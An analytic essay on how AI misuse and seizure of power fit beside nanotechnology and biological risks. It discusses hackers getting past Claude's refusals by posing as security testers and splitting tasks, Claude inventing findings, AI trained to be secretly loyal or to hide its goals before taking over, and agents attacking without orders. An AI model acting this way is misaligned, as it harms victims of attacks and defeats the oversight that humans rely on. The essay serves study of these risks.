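Inspections would work less well for biological weapons than they do for nuclear weapons. A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, and the plants are hard to hide. Biological weapons have no comparable bottleneck, because a small laboratory is enough and microbes multiply by themselves. Nouri and Chyba compare the problem to computer attacks, which societies handle with antivirus software and the police rather than by trying to inspect every computer.

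When biologists learned to move genes between very different organisms in the 1970s, they adopted voluntary rules because they feared accidentally harming laboratory workers and the public, with malice a lesser concern. If the book had been written then, it might well have put biotechnology under unintended consequences. The placement seems to depend partly on which danger people most recently had reason to fear.

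Nouri and Chyba also ask why so few groups have attacked with biological weapons, and whether they lacked the means or the desire. They cite as a model the American diplomat George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, which dealt mostly with Soviet motives and hardly at all with Soviet weapons. Yudkowsky studies the motives of the machine itself. A virus has none, so when Nouri and Chyba consider a deliberate attack, they have to ask about the motives of the people who might use it.

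### A factory that builds factories

Nanotechnology is a closer comparison with superintelligence, because both were hypothetical in 2008. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder begin their chapter by excluding most of what people call nanotechnology, such as the tiny particles in sunscreen, because they don't think these products pose any new global catastrophic risk. Their subject is molecular manufacturing, in which microscopic machines would place molecules exactly where needed and let chemical reactions join them. Millions of these machines working side by side could build objects large enough for people to use.

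Phoenix and Treder imagine a desktop "nanofactory" that would read a design from a computer file and make the product, which could be another nanofactory, from simple chemicals. Nobody has built one yet. Phoenix and Treder thought somebody might do so before 2020 if a programme costing between $100 million and $1 billion began around 2010, and they considered a delay until 2040 implausible.

The editors compare the two technologies directly. They write that the present risk from molecular manufacturing, as from superintelligence, is virtually zero because the technology does not exist, but that the future risk could be extremely severe. Both could also grow by feeding on their own output. Yudkowsky's AI makes improvements that help it make further improvements, and a nanofactory makes more nanofactories. Phoenix and Treder suggest that a nanofactory could double itself and all its supporting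 equipment in as little as a few days, though they call this speculation. If each doubling took three days, one kilogram of factory would become about a million tonnes in 90 days:

2^30 kg ≈ 1.07 billion kg

A country or company with a three-month lead could therefore end up far ahead of everyone else.

The products would also be cheap. Phoenix and Treder expect energy to be the largest cost, at about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which they compare to refining aluminium. The factories could build their own solar collectors, and the main raw material would be carbon.

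Nanotechnology and artificial intelligence differ in how much control their owners would have. A nanofactory would make whatever was in the design file, and its owner could produce a weapon without any skill, though using the weapon might take some. By Yudkowsky's account, someone who built a superintelligence without knowing how to choose its goals would get something they had not asked for.

The editors' language reflects this difference. They write that a technology as powerful as molecular manufacturing "could be used for an indefinite number of purposes, both benign and malign", whereas a superintelligence would manipulate the world to achieve its own goals, "whatever those goals might be". The wording changes in the same way between two consecutive sentences in Bostrom (2009). Nanotechnology might allow people to create weapons more destructive than hydrogen bombs, but with superintelligent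 machines, "their actions" could determine humanity's future.

### Why the weapons come first

Phoenix and Treder discuss six dangers: war, economic disruption, oppressive world government, radically enhanced intelligence, environmental damage and runaway replication. Some of these would fit Part III better. For example, billions of nanofactories might give off enough waste heat to upset the climate. If nanofactories quickly replaced most manufacturing and transport jobs, many people would lose their livelihoods without anyone intending harm.

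Phoenix and Treder conclude that two dangers stand "well above the others": a global war fought with nano-weapons, and domination by governments that possess the technology. They think there is a high probability that at least one will happen before the end of the century.

They argue for this by comparing a nanotechnology arms race with the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence involved two main rivals, and building nuclear weapons is slow, expensive and fairly easy to detect. A small nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum, so many countries could arm themselves quickly and in secret. They could also make most goods at home and would trade less, removing one reason to keep the peace. The winner would also lose less in a war, because robots could do the fighting and factories could soon rebuild what it destroyed.

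The first country to develop the technology would have a strong reason to attack before its rivals caught up. It could be confident that it was first, since a rival that had developed it earlier would already have attacked. Phoenix and Treder ask other researchers to examine their argument carefully, because governments that believe it may start wars for no reason if it is wrong.

The accidents in this argument are mostly accidents with weapons. Phoenix and Treder call the likelihood that somebody will build devastating weapons and accidentally release them "considerable", and suggest that an oversensitive automated system might be the cause. Rival forces might also operate so close together, and react so fast, that a minor incident starts a war. Nobody would want that war, just as nobody wanted one over the Norwegian weather rocket in 1995, but it could happen only because people had already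 built weapons to use against each other.

Many of these weapons would need something like AI. Phoenix and Treder imagine an unmanned aircraft that releases thousands of tiny aircraft, which work together to find targets by sight. They expect the software to take most of the development effort. People would now call such software AI, so the book does cover AI as an instrument of hostile acts, in its nanotechnology chapter. This left Yudkowsky free to write about AI as something that acts for itself.

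### The grey goo problem

The most famous nanotechnology disaster scenario is an accident. Eric Drexler, who first described molecular manufacturing in detail, warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that tiny self-copying machines might escape and consume the living world, which people called "grey goo". This closely resembles the AI catastrophe Yudkowsky describes, because the makers lose control of a machine that, without any malice, converts everything around it into something worthless. If grey goo had still been the main worry in 2008, nanotechnology would have belonged with AI under unintended consequences.

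Drexler had changed his view by then. In June 2004, he and Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*. According to the abstract, which Boing Boing (2004) quoted, nanotechnology can be inherently safe because manufacturing systems do not need to move about, live off natural resources or gradually mutate. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) added that systems that do not replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient.

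A nanofactory can produce a copy of itself, but only if someone gives it the design, the power and the right chemicals. A machine that replicated in the wild would have to do far more. It would have to:

- move around, or at least drift
- find raw materials and turn them into parts and fuel
- carry a complete set of plans for itself, and a computer large enough to process them.

It could not spread if any of these were missing, so engineers would be very unlikely to make one by mistake, much as a car manufacturer is unlikely to produce a car that mines its own iron ore. In their 2008 chapter, Phoenix and Treder say that developing molecular manufacturing appears to pose no risk of accidentally creating such machines.

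Phoenix and Treder still think somebody could deliberately build a runaway self-replicating machine. It would have no obvious commercial value and little military value, since ordinary weapons would work better, but it might appeal to irresponsible hobbyists, apocalyptic sects or blackmailers. Cleaning up afterwards might be impossible. They therefore treat the best-known accident scenario in nanotechnology as something people would have to cause on purpose.

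Their case is not entirely independent of Drexler's, since Phoenix co-wrote both the paper and the chapter. The paper was also an attempt to improve nanotechnology's reputation. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, announced it in a press release, *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004), and Drexler complained that grey goo had distracted people from serious questions, including strategic competition. The argument shows that engineers could avoid runaway replicators, but not that every engineer would, and it does not rule out other accidents.

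If Phoenix and Drexler are right, though, the safe design is also the efficient one, and a manufacturer who cared only about profit would choose it anyway. Yudkowsky expected the reverse for AI, since a careless builder could make a powerful system far more easily than a Friendly one. This is probably the best reason for treating the two technologies differently. Engineers can largely design out runaway replication in nanotechnology, which leaves deliberate misuse as the main worry, whereas nobody in 2008 knew how to prevent accidents with AI through design.

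### Bostrom's list of 2002

Bostrom had already distinguished between the two technologies in the same way in his 2002 paper, which lists possible "bangs" roughly in order of probability. He defined a bang as a sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth.

He puts "Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology" first, above nuclear war, and lists accidental misuse separately in sixth place. He considers an accident the smaller concern because engineers could prevent one in several ways. They could avoid self-replication, or make the machines depend on a rare chemical that does not exist in the wild. They could also keep the machines in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working.

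Superintelligence has only one entry among the bangs, "Badly programmed superintelligence", in fourth place. Bostrom writes that "we might make a mistake" and give it goals that lead it to destroy humanity. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and the superintelligence turns the whole solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. He has no entry for someone deliberately giving a superintelligence murderous goals.

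AI appears again among the "shrieks", in which a technologically advanced civilisation emerges but achieves only a narrow part of what would be desirable. The entry on "Flawed superintelligence" also concerns goals that a superintelligence's makers gave it by mistake. But in the next entry, on a repressive world government, Bostrom suggests that a small group might control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. The future could then reflect only that group's peculiar values.

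Bostrom knew by 2002 that people might deliberately use a superintelligence at everyone else's expense, but he listed this as a danger of tyranny, which is why it is missing from his AI entries. Its absence there does not mean he thought AI could only go wrong by mistake.

Bostrom also thought that accidents and deliberate acts were sometimes hard to separate. People could use nuclear technology only in reactors, which cannot destroy the planet, but governments also built bombs and kept them on alert, which created a risk of accidental war. He thought military uses of nanotechnology could create the same kind of risk. Governments might even make their weapons systems less safe on purpose, because a threat is more frightening if they do not fully control it. He did not extend these points to AI.

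### The Oxford survey

The survey from the Future of Humanity Institute's conference of 17–20 July 2008 also separated weapons from accidents for nanotechnology but not for AI. Sandberg and Bostrom reported median guesses for disasters before 2100 that killed a million or a billion people, as well as for extinction:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
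|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The participants agreed with Phoenix and Treder that weapons were the main danger from nanotechnology. Their median estimate of the probability of a million deaths was five times as high for weapons as for an accident, and ten times as high for both a billion deaths and extinction.

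In the survey, the median estimate was lower for extinction than for a billion deaths for every cause except AI, where the two were equal. This matches the editors' expectation that superintelligence would leave people either completely safe or completely doomed, although the two medians may come from different respondents.

The single line for AI does not prove that the participants expected only accidents. It covered everyone "killed by superintelligent AI", which would presumably include the victims of someone using such an AI as a weapon. Deaths from less capable AI weapons would presumably count towards the total for all wars.

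Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people replied. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. They also warned of "unpacking bias", the tendency to give a risk a higher total probability when a question divides it into parts. If the organisers had asked separately about AI accidents and AI weapons, as they did for nanotechnology, participants might have judged AI more dangerous overall.

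Bostrom worked on the survey, the 2002 paper and the book, so the first two are not independent support for the book's placements. They are good evidence of how he classified these risks, but weaker evidence that other researchers would have classified them the same way.

In their policy suggestions, however, some participants wanted policymakers to avoid funding emerging technologies such as nanotechnology and AI. Others wanted crash programmes, partly to make sure that the technologies ended up "in the right hands". Anyone who recommended this for AI must have thought that its owners could direct it and that some owners would be worse than others.

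## Deliberate misuse: the 2025 AI-run espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, found that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. People had closely directed earlier attacks that used AI, but Anthropic reported that the AI carried out most of this one itself.

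In the 2025 campaign, hackers directed Claude well enough to steal secrets with it. The best argument for classing AI as a risk of unintended consequences is that nobody knows how to direct a superintelligence, but that argument doesn't apply here because Claude was not a superintelligence.

### What the hackers did and what Claude did

Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins and did not name the victims.

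Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pattern and pace of the activity, which peaked at several operations per second, far too fast for a person. The hackers chose the targets and made the main decisions: when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack.

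Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of request. The hackers got around the training by pretending to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by giving Claude small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

Claude also made a lot of mistakes. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check all its findings, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

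Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning the hackers' accounts as it found them and notifying the authorities and affected organisations. Some intrusions may have continued, because Anthropic found signs that the hackers had already passed their access to other teams.

### What outsiders doubted

Outsiders could check very little of this. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained that Anthropic had left out the "indicators of compromise" that investigators usually publish. These are technical traces of things such as the attackers' tools and computers, which let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. The security expert Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the whole thing "a marketing stunt".

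The evidence against China was also thin. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* noted that Anthropic had not explained how it connected the hackers to the Chinese government, and the Chinese embassy in Washington denied any involvement. A columnist for SC Media pointed out that government agencies, victims and independent researchers usually add their own evidence when someone exposes a state espionage campaign.

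The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

Others thought Anthropic had overstated how much the AI did. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Murray was not surprised that Claude Code could do much of the work, since many hacking tasks resemble ordinary programming. He doubted that it had worked as reliably as Anthropic implied, and suggested that its errors might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

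Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, defended the report against critics who emphasized that the hackers used ordinary, freely available tools, which defenders should find easy to detect. Uren replied that the new element was the automated system that ran the tools, and he thought the campaign looked more like a research project on AI hacking than a normal intelligence operation. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building this system took the hackers a great deal of human effort, but that one person could then do the work of about ten. The 80 to 90% figure seems to leave out that earlier effort, so it probably overstates the AI's share of the whole project.

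Later reports make the general claim easier to believe, though they do not settle the details of the 2025 case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to individuals. One case is a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Microsoft had already described the group's method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. According to Morris, in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, Google says that hackers linked to China have automated large parts of their break-ins and can complete some campaigns in under six hours. China's embassy also rejected those allegations. Google and Anthropic both sell AI, so neither is disinterested, but the evidence for the pattern now comes from more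 than one company.

### Whose intention counts

The 2025 campaign was a hostile act in the 2008 book's sense because people picked the victims, wanted their secrets and approved the attacks. This would be true even if Anthropic blamed the wrong country. In the terms of Yudkowsky's chapter, Claude supplied much of the capability by doing a large share of the work, but the motive came from the hackers.

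The book discusses the mousepox research under hostile acts because others might misuse it, even though the researchers meant no harm to people. If the editors had treated AI the same way, the hackers' intentions would determine where this case belongs. That would put it under hostile acts, though someone could argue for Part III because the espionage was, from Anthropic's side, an unintended consequence of releasing a useful programming tool.

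The campaign also shows that people can misuse an AI they have little control over. The hackers had to deceive Claude to get its help, and could not trust what it told them. Uren points out that this hardly matters to criminals or spies who attack many organisations and don't mind which ones they get into. It matters much more to an intelligence agency with a single well-guarded target, because one blunder could expose the operation.

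Claude's false reports were accidents in the narrow sense that the system failed to do what its makers or its users wanted, and they probably reduced the harm. The campaign itself was still intentional, unlike the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out without orders.

### How misuse entered the classifications

Ten years earlier, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) had sorted the ways an AI system might become dangerous according to when and why it happens. A system could become dangerous before or after people put it to use. Somebody could make it dangerous on purpose or by mistake, something in its environment could do so, such as a cosmic ray that flips a crucial bit in the computer's memory, or it could become dangerous independently by changing itself.

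| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer sabotages the software | Someone lies to a safe AI or orders it to break the law |
| By mistake | The designers give it the wrong goals | It misunderstands a command |
| Environment | People run an AI they received in a signal from space | A hardware fault changes its behaviour |
| Independently | It develops its own goals while improving itself | It hides its intentions, then takes over |

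The 2025 campaign belongs in the second cell of the top row. Yampolskiy anticipated that people might lie to an AI to make it do harm.

Yampolskiy observed that most work on AI safety concerned poor design, which was also the subject of Yudkowsky's chapter. He thought deliberate malice was more important, because a malicious designer could build in every fault that others might introduce by accident, making the resulting AI the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. He added that sceptics can dismiss design faults as problems that may never appear in practice, but cannot say this of a machine designed to be dangerous.

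This argument is mostly about how bad a malicious AI could be, not how likely anyone is to build one. Many more people want to build useful AI than murderous AI, and they have more money. If mistakes could be as deadly as malice, they might still be the greater risk because there are more well-meaning projects than malicious ones.

Yampolskiy's distinction between purpose and mistake is also unclear in some cases. He imagines the Islamic State building an AI to enforce Sharia law and the West building one to enforce liberal democracy. Each side would consider the other's AI malevolent. He lists both under mistakes, although each AI does exactly what its builders intended. The same problem arises with Yudkowsky's example of a programmer who writes a favourite political system into an AI. *The AI risk repository* used Yampolskiy's table as the starting point for its own coding of causes.

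Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* as the first comprehensive study of AI and malicious intent. It reported on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. Two of its 26 authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later helped to found Anthropic. The report defined malicious use broadly, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It contrasted this with AI safety research, which dealt with unintended harm. It also excluded indirect harms, such as mass unemployment or a race between developers who cut corners on safety.

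Brundage and colleagues also considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Yudkowsky hardly discusses who is using the AI in his chapter, but that question is unavoidable with ordinary software. Brundage and colleagues write that AI, like human intelligence, has both good and bad uses. A program that finds weaknesses in software, for example, can help people repair the software or attack it.

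*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more victims. One of its examples is the personalised fraudulent email, which used to require a skilled person to research each victim. It also predicted that hackers would use AI to select targets and evade detection. Both predictions have held up well.

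Another prediction was that attacks would become harder to trace. The 2025 hackers may have made themselves easier to trace by running their operation through a commercial service whose owner could examine their requests. Investigators could lose this advantage, because Google reports that some hackers now install open-source models on the networks they have broken into, where no AI company can watch them or enforce safeguards.

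### From theft to catastrophe

These cases are serious crimes, but none comes close to the 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage that *Global Catastrophic Risks* would count as a global catastrophe. In a separate analysis, Anthropic reports that it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It describes the cases it chose to publish in September 2026 as more notable than typical misuse. In one, the Russian group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. In another, criminals got into an airline's systems that held records of tens of millions of passengers.

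Brundage and colleagues had expected something like this. They reasoned that governments and large companies have the most to lose and would adopt good defences first, so the largest attacks, such as one on a facility holding weapons of mass destruction, would be the least likely. They thought a steady run of small and medium-sized attacks was a more realistic worry, since it could wear away people's trust in each other and in their governments.

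Their reassurance doesn't apply well to biological weapons. Someone who releases a contagious disease doesn't need to defeat the best-defended organisation in the country, because the disease can spread among people who have no defence. The most plausible way for misuse of AI to reach the book's threshold is therefore by helping someone make such a weapon.

#### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous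 requests.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a laboratory, materials and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main result was that 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

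Other results were slightly more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or hindered people, but it probably did not triple their chances.

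The AI users lost some confidence in the models over the weeks, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do laboratory work may teach a beginner more than reading about it. Beginners may also know too little to notice a model's wrong answers, which were common when participants asked for genetic sequences.

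The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. The trial may also have made the work easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to find the materials and equipment and then join the separate steps into one project.

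#### What Anthropic reports about its newer models

A well-funded group with trained biologists is also more likely to cause a catastrophe than the novices in the trial, and AI might give it help that a beginner could not use.

Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic model, describes CB-2 weapons as capable of far more damage than COVID-19.

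In its June 2026 system card, which describes a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model but judged that it had not reached CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it released a version with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. The CB-1 rating may be partly a precaution, since the newsletter *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it difficult to say whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons.

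Anthropic's later findings are similar. In July it put Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 and not CB-2, and in September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, noted that the most recent automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May, when Anthropic released an earlier model.

A model could stay below CB-2 and still contribute to a global catastrophe as the 2008 book defines one. COVID-19 meets that definition, since estimates of its excess deaths are well above 10 million, and CB-2 concerns weapons far worse than COVID-19. A known disease made with CB-1 help might be enough to cause such a catastrophe.

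These ratings are also Anthropic's judgements of its own products. The company has commercial reasons both to advertise how capable its models are and to conclude that they are safe enough to sell. The ratings are based on tests, not actual attacks. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, WDBO reported, but such research would still fall short of a weapon.

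### Comparing misuse with mistakes

The documented cases are weak evidence about whether misuse or the catastrophe Yudkowsky described is more likely to kill people on the scale the 2008 editors had in mind. Hackers can misuse AI that already exists, while his scenario requires a superintelligence, which nobody had built in 2025, so the record could not have included it, however likely it was. And no misuse of AI has yet killed people on that scale.

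The 2025 campaign shows that the book's classification of AI as a risk of unintended consequences was incomplete. The editors put biotechnology and nanotechnology under hostile acts, in Part IV, before either had caused a catastrophe. By that standard, the deliberate use of AI to harm others also deserved a place in Part IV, in addition to Yudkowsky's chapter in Part III.

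## Seizing and keeping power: the totalitarianism chapter and AI

The 2025 hackers wanted other people's secrets, but someone with much better AI might want to rule a country. Bostrom and Ćirković include a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on how such rule could become permanent, which closes Part IV, on hostile acts. Caplan mentions AI once, in a footnote, where he dismisses it as a route to world domination.

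By the book's measure of 10 million deaths, totalitarian governments have already caused several global catastrophes. Caplan estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. These governments wanted to change human nature, which required terror on a huge scale because people don't want to change. But none of the three stayed totalitarian for long, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. He thinks totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk if it always ends quickly.

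### Succession and the example of freer countries

Caplan argues that poor performance did not cause these systems to collapse. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because a tyrant died and someone less committed eventually took over. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet slave labourers, Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and Deng Xiaoping effectively returned farming to private hands. Caplan thinks the ruling parties could have prevented much of this. The Politburo could have considered only hardliners when it chose a leader in 1985, and Mao could have killed everyone he suspected of capitalist sympathies, including Deng.

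The second limit is the example of freer countries. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this and lose faith. A regime can close its borders, as communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk. Totalitarian rulers could avoid both dangers if no free countries existed, either because one totalitarian government ruled the world or a few divided it between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*.

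Caplan thinks several technologies could help totalitarian regimes with succession. The main threat came from secret sceptics inside the party, and brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose them. New psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. Life extension would postpone succession, and Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would still be in power if they could have stayed in peak condition forever. He doesn't think surveillance would help with succession. Two-way televisions like Orwell's would make it easier to catch dissidents, but dissidents were never the main threat. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand people a year.

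Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He then says how the number would change under different conditions:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
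| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan's estimate varies about threefold depending on who controls genetic screening, and 250-fold depending on the number of countries. If the last two rows were the only possibilities, his overall 5% would imply roughly a one-in-five chance of a single world government. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a "highly simplified calculation".

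Most people would survive a totalitarian regime. Even in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of the population than any other totalitarian government, 75% were still alive after three years. But a permanent regime would meet the editors' definition of an existential catastrophe, because it would make life drastically and permanently worse. Caplan suggests that it might be worse than extinction.

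In his footnote on AI, Caplan responds to a 2006 article in which Bostrom suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thinks modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. He expects a world government to begin democratically or not at all, and perhaps decay into tyranny later. He does not discuss how little time a conqueror might need. In other chapters of the same book, Phoenix and Treder write that nanofactories could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage, and Yudkowsky writes that an AI might need only weeks.

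### AI in place of accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, take seriously the kind of danger that Caplan dismissed, though they start with the takeover of a single country. They assume AI better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They stress that AI was far from this level when they published the report in April 2025, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

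Such AI could also be very numerous. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for one human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between

10^23 / 10^17 = 1 million and 10^23 / 10^13 = 10 billion

human-equivalent workers.

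Today even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and workers can strike. A coup needs few people if the rest of the army stands aside. In Dahomey (now Benin), 60 soldiers overthrew the president in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Coup attempts are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI will let a leader do without this cooperation. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. Developers would then train the robots to follow both his orders and the law, and nobody would settle which comes first. Davidson and colleagues find this more plausible than an army knowingly buying robots for a coup.

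The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced the research staff with obedient AI systems. He could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next. Eventually the army could buy robots that passed every test but would obey him instead of the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues concede that with the technology of 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work, which others at the company would probably have noticed. Detection may also improve. They cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which auditors who could see a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. But if one company is far ahead, outsiders may not understand its systems well enough to audit them.

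The third mechanism is exclusive access. A company might keep its most capable models from the public for good safety reasons, and then from most of its staff, while its chief executive or the president still used them. That person could use the models to hack the army's robots or secretly design new weapons. Davidson and colleagues also describe a route that might not need force, in which a head of state uses AI to win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and prosecute opponents selectively, until nobody can stop him from dissolving the legislature.

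### What AI would do to Caplan's two limits

A totalitarian leader needs a party to carry out his orders, and sceptical successors come from that party. If AI carried out the orders, he could do without most of the party. Davidson and colleagues point out that a new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take power. Officials' private doubts would then matter much less, and the ruler would have less need for brain scans.

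The ruler would still die, but Davidson and colleagues cite an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that advanced AI could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely, which would solve the succession problem without keeping anyone alive. Preserving a regime this way is harder than staging a coup. If the AI only follows orders, someone has to give them after the ruler's death, and the heir could be another Khrushchev with even more power to change things. To prevent that, the ruler would have to specify his aims well enough for the AI to keep to them in circumstances he hadn't foreseen. Yudkowsky's chapter explains why this is so difficult. Until someone solves that problem, AI will probably do more to help a tyrant take power than to help his regime outlive him.

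AI could weaken the second limit by reducing the disadvantages of isolation. Closed regimes fell behind because they had to borrow ideas from abroad, but a country with millions of AI researchers might produce enough of its own. It might also get far enough ahead to dominate other countries. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it could stop them from developing powerful AI, or build weapons that upset the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did. A coup in the United States, or perhaps later in China, could then lead to control of the whole world, leaving no freer country for comparison.

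This is essentially Bostrom's suggestion in Caplan's footnote, and it depends on how long the lead lasts. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) describes Davidson's work as focusing on the speed of AI progress and, more recently, on coups. He gives a 40% chance that in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. A rival only four months behind could then have AI three years out of date. Modern communications would spread news of a breakthrough, as Caplan said, but that would not help a rival catch up in time. However, the 40% is one researcher's forecast, and if progress is slower, Caplan's reply is still a good one.

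### Why it might fail

Democracies already have courts, legislatures and competition law to check power, but Davidson and colleagues argue that these work slowly. Complex antitrust cases often take years, and a company could become very powerful in the meantime. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that existing checks are weak in areas where governments have exclusive powers, such as the military, intelligence and policing. AI companies often can't monitor how officials use their products, because government contracts require them to keep no data, and legislatures often lack the access and capacity to monitor this use themselves. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be left to refuse an unlawful order.

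That last point assumes that AI would obey orders that a person would refuse. Developers could instead train AI to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, and an army of such machines might be harder to corrupt than a human one. The difficulty would come in a constitutional crisis, when rival authorities disagree about what is legal and officers may not trust a machine to decide.

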